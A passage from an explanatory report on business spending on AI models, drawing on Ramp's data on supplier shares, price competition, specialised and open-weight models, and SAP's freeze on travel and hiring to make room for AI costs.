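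Suppliers also compete on price, and a customer who finds a model too expensive can switch without capping anyone, so the price cuts can't be attributed to caps alone. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points from September. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI's growth to put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices.

Specialised models also push spending down. Kharazian's *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (2026) reports that TypeSafe AI is the fastest-growing software supplier. Its model Jev is designed for specific business tasks and uses few tokens, and about 1% of Ramp's businesses had adopted it within a month. Image and video models push spending up because they are expensive to use, but so far businesses use them mainly for marketing.

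The expensive models Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra accounted for 69.5% of spending on models in October, up from 67.7% a month earlier. This is some evidence against the view that basic models can do nearly everything, but it could also mean that companies are reserving frontier models for the work that costs the most.

Chinese open-weight models have affected token counts much more than revenue. The Financial Times reported in June that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in tokens used on OpenRouter. If Chinese models accounted for 60% of tokens at the June prices cited earlier (18 cents per million tokens for the cheapest Chinese models and $4 for leading models), they would account for about 6% of spending.

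The shift to open-weight models was small among Ramp's customers. In August, 6.4% of businesses that paid for AI used platforms offering open-weight models, up from 6.1% in July. The share using the models themselves was probably lower, because these platforms also sell access to closed models. Ramp concluded that Chinese and open-weight models weren't driving the fall in spending. Its data could miss some use by companies that run these models on their own machines, since they pay no model supplier.

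But adoption is still growing, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, appeared twice in Ramp's October list of fast-growing suppliers. A cheap alternative can also push prices down before many customers switch to it, because they can use it to bargain with their current suppliers. That may be happening, but Ramp's data don't show how much it has contributed to the price cuts.

### SAP's freeze on travel and hiring

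Some companies cut other spending to pay for AI. The German software company SAP suspended most travel and hiring in the summer of 2026 because of the soaring cost of AI, according to 404 Media's *Software Giant SAP Stops Most Travel and Hiring*. SAP made exceptions only for travel and hiring related to AI. The article draws on an internal email that Bloomberg reported on in July.

The freeze was still in force when 404 Media published its article, according to an unnamed current employee. The employee also said that SAP was rolling out a new AI tool to the whole company, and guessed that this would "massively" increase costs. The guess is not evidence of what the tool costs, but the employee's account is consistent with SAP trying to make room for AI in its budget instead of using less of it.

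The case is better evidence of SAP's priorities than of how much its employees spend on AI. SAP sells software with AI features, so its costs may include running models for customers as well as for staff. The article gives no figure for either cost or for the savings from the freeze. If customers' use accounts for most of the increase, capping employees' AI use would not have saved SAP enough to avoid the freeze.
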